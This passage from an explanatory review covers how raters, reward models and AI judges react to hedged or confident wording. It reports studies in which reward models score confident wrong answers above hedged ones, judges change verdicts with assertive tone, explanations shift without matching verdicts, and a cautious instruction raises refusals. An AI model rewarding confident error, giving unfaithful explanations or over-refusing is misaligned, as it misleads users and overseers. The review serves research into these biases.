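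Length is a second problem, because longer texts have more room for hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in reward models, describes a set of 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answers contained 6.05 hedge words on average and the rejected ones 4.43. But the chosen answers were also longer, at 138.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 107.2. Per hundred tokens, the chosen answers had 4.4 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.1, so most of the apparent preference for hedging disappears.

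Instructing a model to change its tone doesn't fully avoid these problems either. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

Preference data that contains only the texts and the choices doesn't show why a rater rejected a hedged answer. One rater may reject it because "I'm not sure" sounds weak, and another because she reasons that a doubtful system is probably wrong. A third may read the answer more closely because of the hedge and find a mistake. In the elaboration likelihood model, the hedge acts as a cue for the first rater, an argument for the second and an influence on scrutiny for the third. A fourth rater may find the mistake without noticing the hedge.

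### Reward models that mark down hedges

Researchers can isolate the effect of certainty more easily in a reward model, because they can give it the same answer in two wordings and compare the scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open-source reward model trained on the four datasets. The model scored replies that consisted only of an opening, such as "I think it's", to questions such as "What is the capital of X?". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

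The order matches the raters' preferences, but the differences look much larger than any in the datasets. Training may have magnified a slight preference. Or the reward model may have seldom been trained on replies that stopped before giving an answer, which would make its scores for them unreliable.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on complete answers to questions of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Each answer began with either "The answer is…" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argued that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

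All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average. The penalty on hedging has therefore persisted beyond the models and datasets in which researchers first found it.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove it. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and used the difference between the averages as a direction, *p*, that represents hedging. If *h* is the list for a new answer and *p* has length 1, the reward model then scores *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*, which is *h* without its hedging component.

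This reduced the penalty in all five models, while their average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. Since the models still judged other answers about as well, the penalty seems to be a deduction for wording, separate from the assessment of content. A cue would produce a similar pattern in a person's ratings.

A second test complicates this. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and recorded which label the models scored highest. That label was at most weakly related to whether the answer was right, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.35. Removing the models' response to the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose higher scores for confident labels had partly reflected whether the answer was right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that every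 reward model tested scored answers higher when they carried a high confidence number, though by varying amounts.

Reward models can score expressions of doubt highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to rank one-word replies to questions about the best thing and the worst thing. Several models ranked words such as "depends", "disputed", "subjective" and "unsure" high. Refusing to commit seems to score well on matters of opinion but poorly on questions of fact. Raters may make the same distinction, which would be reasonable, since "it depends" is often the right answer to a question about what is best.

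### AI systems as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers added wording that expressed certainty or uncertainty without changing the answers' content, and gave each judge a reference answer for comparison. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

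| Judge | Right answers, plain (%) | Right answers, hedged (%) | Wrong answers, plain (%) | Wrong answers, hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

For four of the five judges, hedging lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which resembles a negative cue. GPT-4 Turbo showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The larger judges were generally steadier, although GPT-4o still rejected many hedged right answers. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because one of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and under a strict standard a reply that begins this way could count as not answering the question.

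In a second task, the judges chose between a right and a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B picked the right answer 77.0 per cent of the time when both were plain, 84.1 per cent when the wrong one sounded certain and 46.8 per cent when the right one was hedged. The judges thus preferred plain answers to certain ones and certain answers to hedged ones, the same order as in the human preference data.

The researchers also gave 100 of the factual answers to people, with three people judging each version. The judges were 87.3 per cent accurate on both plain and certain answers and 87.0 per cent accurate on hedged ones. The researchers conclude that human judges go by correctness and have no bias against hedges, but there were only nine judges, and all of them had the reference answer. Under the multiple-roles postulate, certainty should have little influence when the answer is easy to check. Hosking and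 colleagues' workers had to find the errors themselves, and tone seems to have mattered a great deal there.

These judges are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that an answer's position no longer has much effect on the verdicts of judges released in 2026, but that length, emotional tone and appeals to authority still do.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) varied certainty directly by rewording one of two answers more assertively. This shifted the judge's verdicts by at most 2 percentage points with one kind of prompt, 4 to 11 with the baseline prompt and 8 to 14 with a third. Assertiveness seems to have helped an answer here, whereas a phrase such as "very confidently" did not in the 2024 tests. Rewriting a whole answer in a firmer tone may make it read better, while announcing certainty can sound odd.

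Researchers also use "hedged" inconsistently. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) illustrates its test of confidence bias with a false answer that begins "It is an indisputable fact that" and a correct answer that is labelled "hedged" but expresses no doubt. A judge that passes this test has resisted emphatic wording, but the example doesn't show how it treats hedges, which human raters and reward models mark down.

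Calling any of these effects a cue or a bias is only an analogy. In the theory, a variable's role depends on a person's motivation and ability to think, but an AI judge has no personal stake in the issue and does not get bored. Experimenters can change how long it reasons before its verdict, but more reasoning may not affect a language model the way personal relevance affects a student. The theory fits a reward model even less well, because a reward model typically does the same computation for every answer and so has no elaboration continuum.

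The judges' explanations don't solve the problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, the explanations changed when one answer became more assertive, even when the verdict stayed the same. Persuasion researchers already worry that people list thoughts to justify an opinion they reached another way. With an AI judge there is even less reason to assume that the written explanation records what produced the verdict. It is safer to describe what changed, such as "hedging lowers acceptance of right answers by 19 points", without assigning certainty a role defined for human persuasion.

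### Raters' effort, expertise and time

The model's predictions about human raters are clearest when researchers know how hard the raters were thinking, which preference datasets seldom record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may fall back on rules of thumb and surface features, and that a forced choice hides uncertainty. It suggests letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". Those options would help research on certainty, because a confident tone could most easily sway raters who can't tell which answer is right.

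An experiment could test the warning about time pressure by giving raters more time and checking whether the effect of certainty shrinks. Nobody appears to have run one, or to have compared how experts and crowdworkers respond to an answer's stated certainty.

The nearest comparison is a study of empathy, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which crowdworkers agreed poorly with trained experts and gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 measures. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers may replace a hard judgement with an easier one based on how the text makes them feel. If that also happens with factual answers, how certain an answer sounds should influence crowdworkers more than experts. But an expert who knows the subject can both check an answer more easily and judge it more carefully, so a difference between the two groups would not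 show which of these caused it.

Researchers can record raters' effort as they work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks how annotators read as they choose between two answers, including the order in which they move between the texts and which parts they focus on. If raters reread the claims in hedged answers and skimmed those in confidently worded ones, that would be more direct evidence of a change in scrutiny than a list of chosen and rejected answers. But a longer reading time could mean either that a rater was weighing a claim or that the wording was confusing.

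Developers could also ask annotators to judge certainty explicitly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, includes a rubric for scoring whether a text's confidence matches its correctness. It treats an answer that expresses no doubt as confident. Under such a rubric, an overconfident wrong answer should lose more marks than a precise admission of doubt. However, annotators need to know whether the answer is correct to apply the rubric, and those who have to guess may rely on the answer's confidence.
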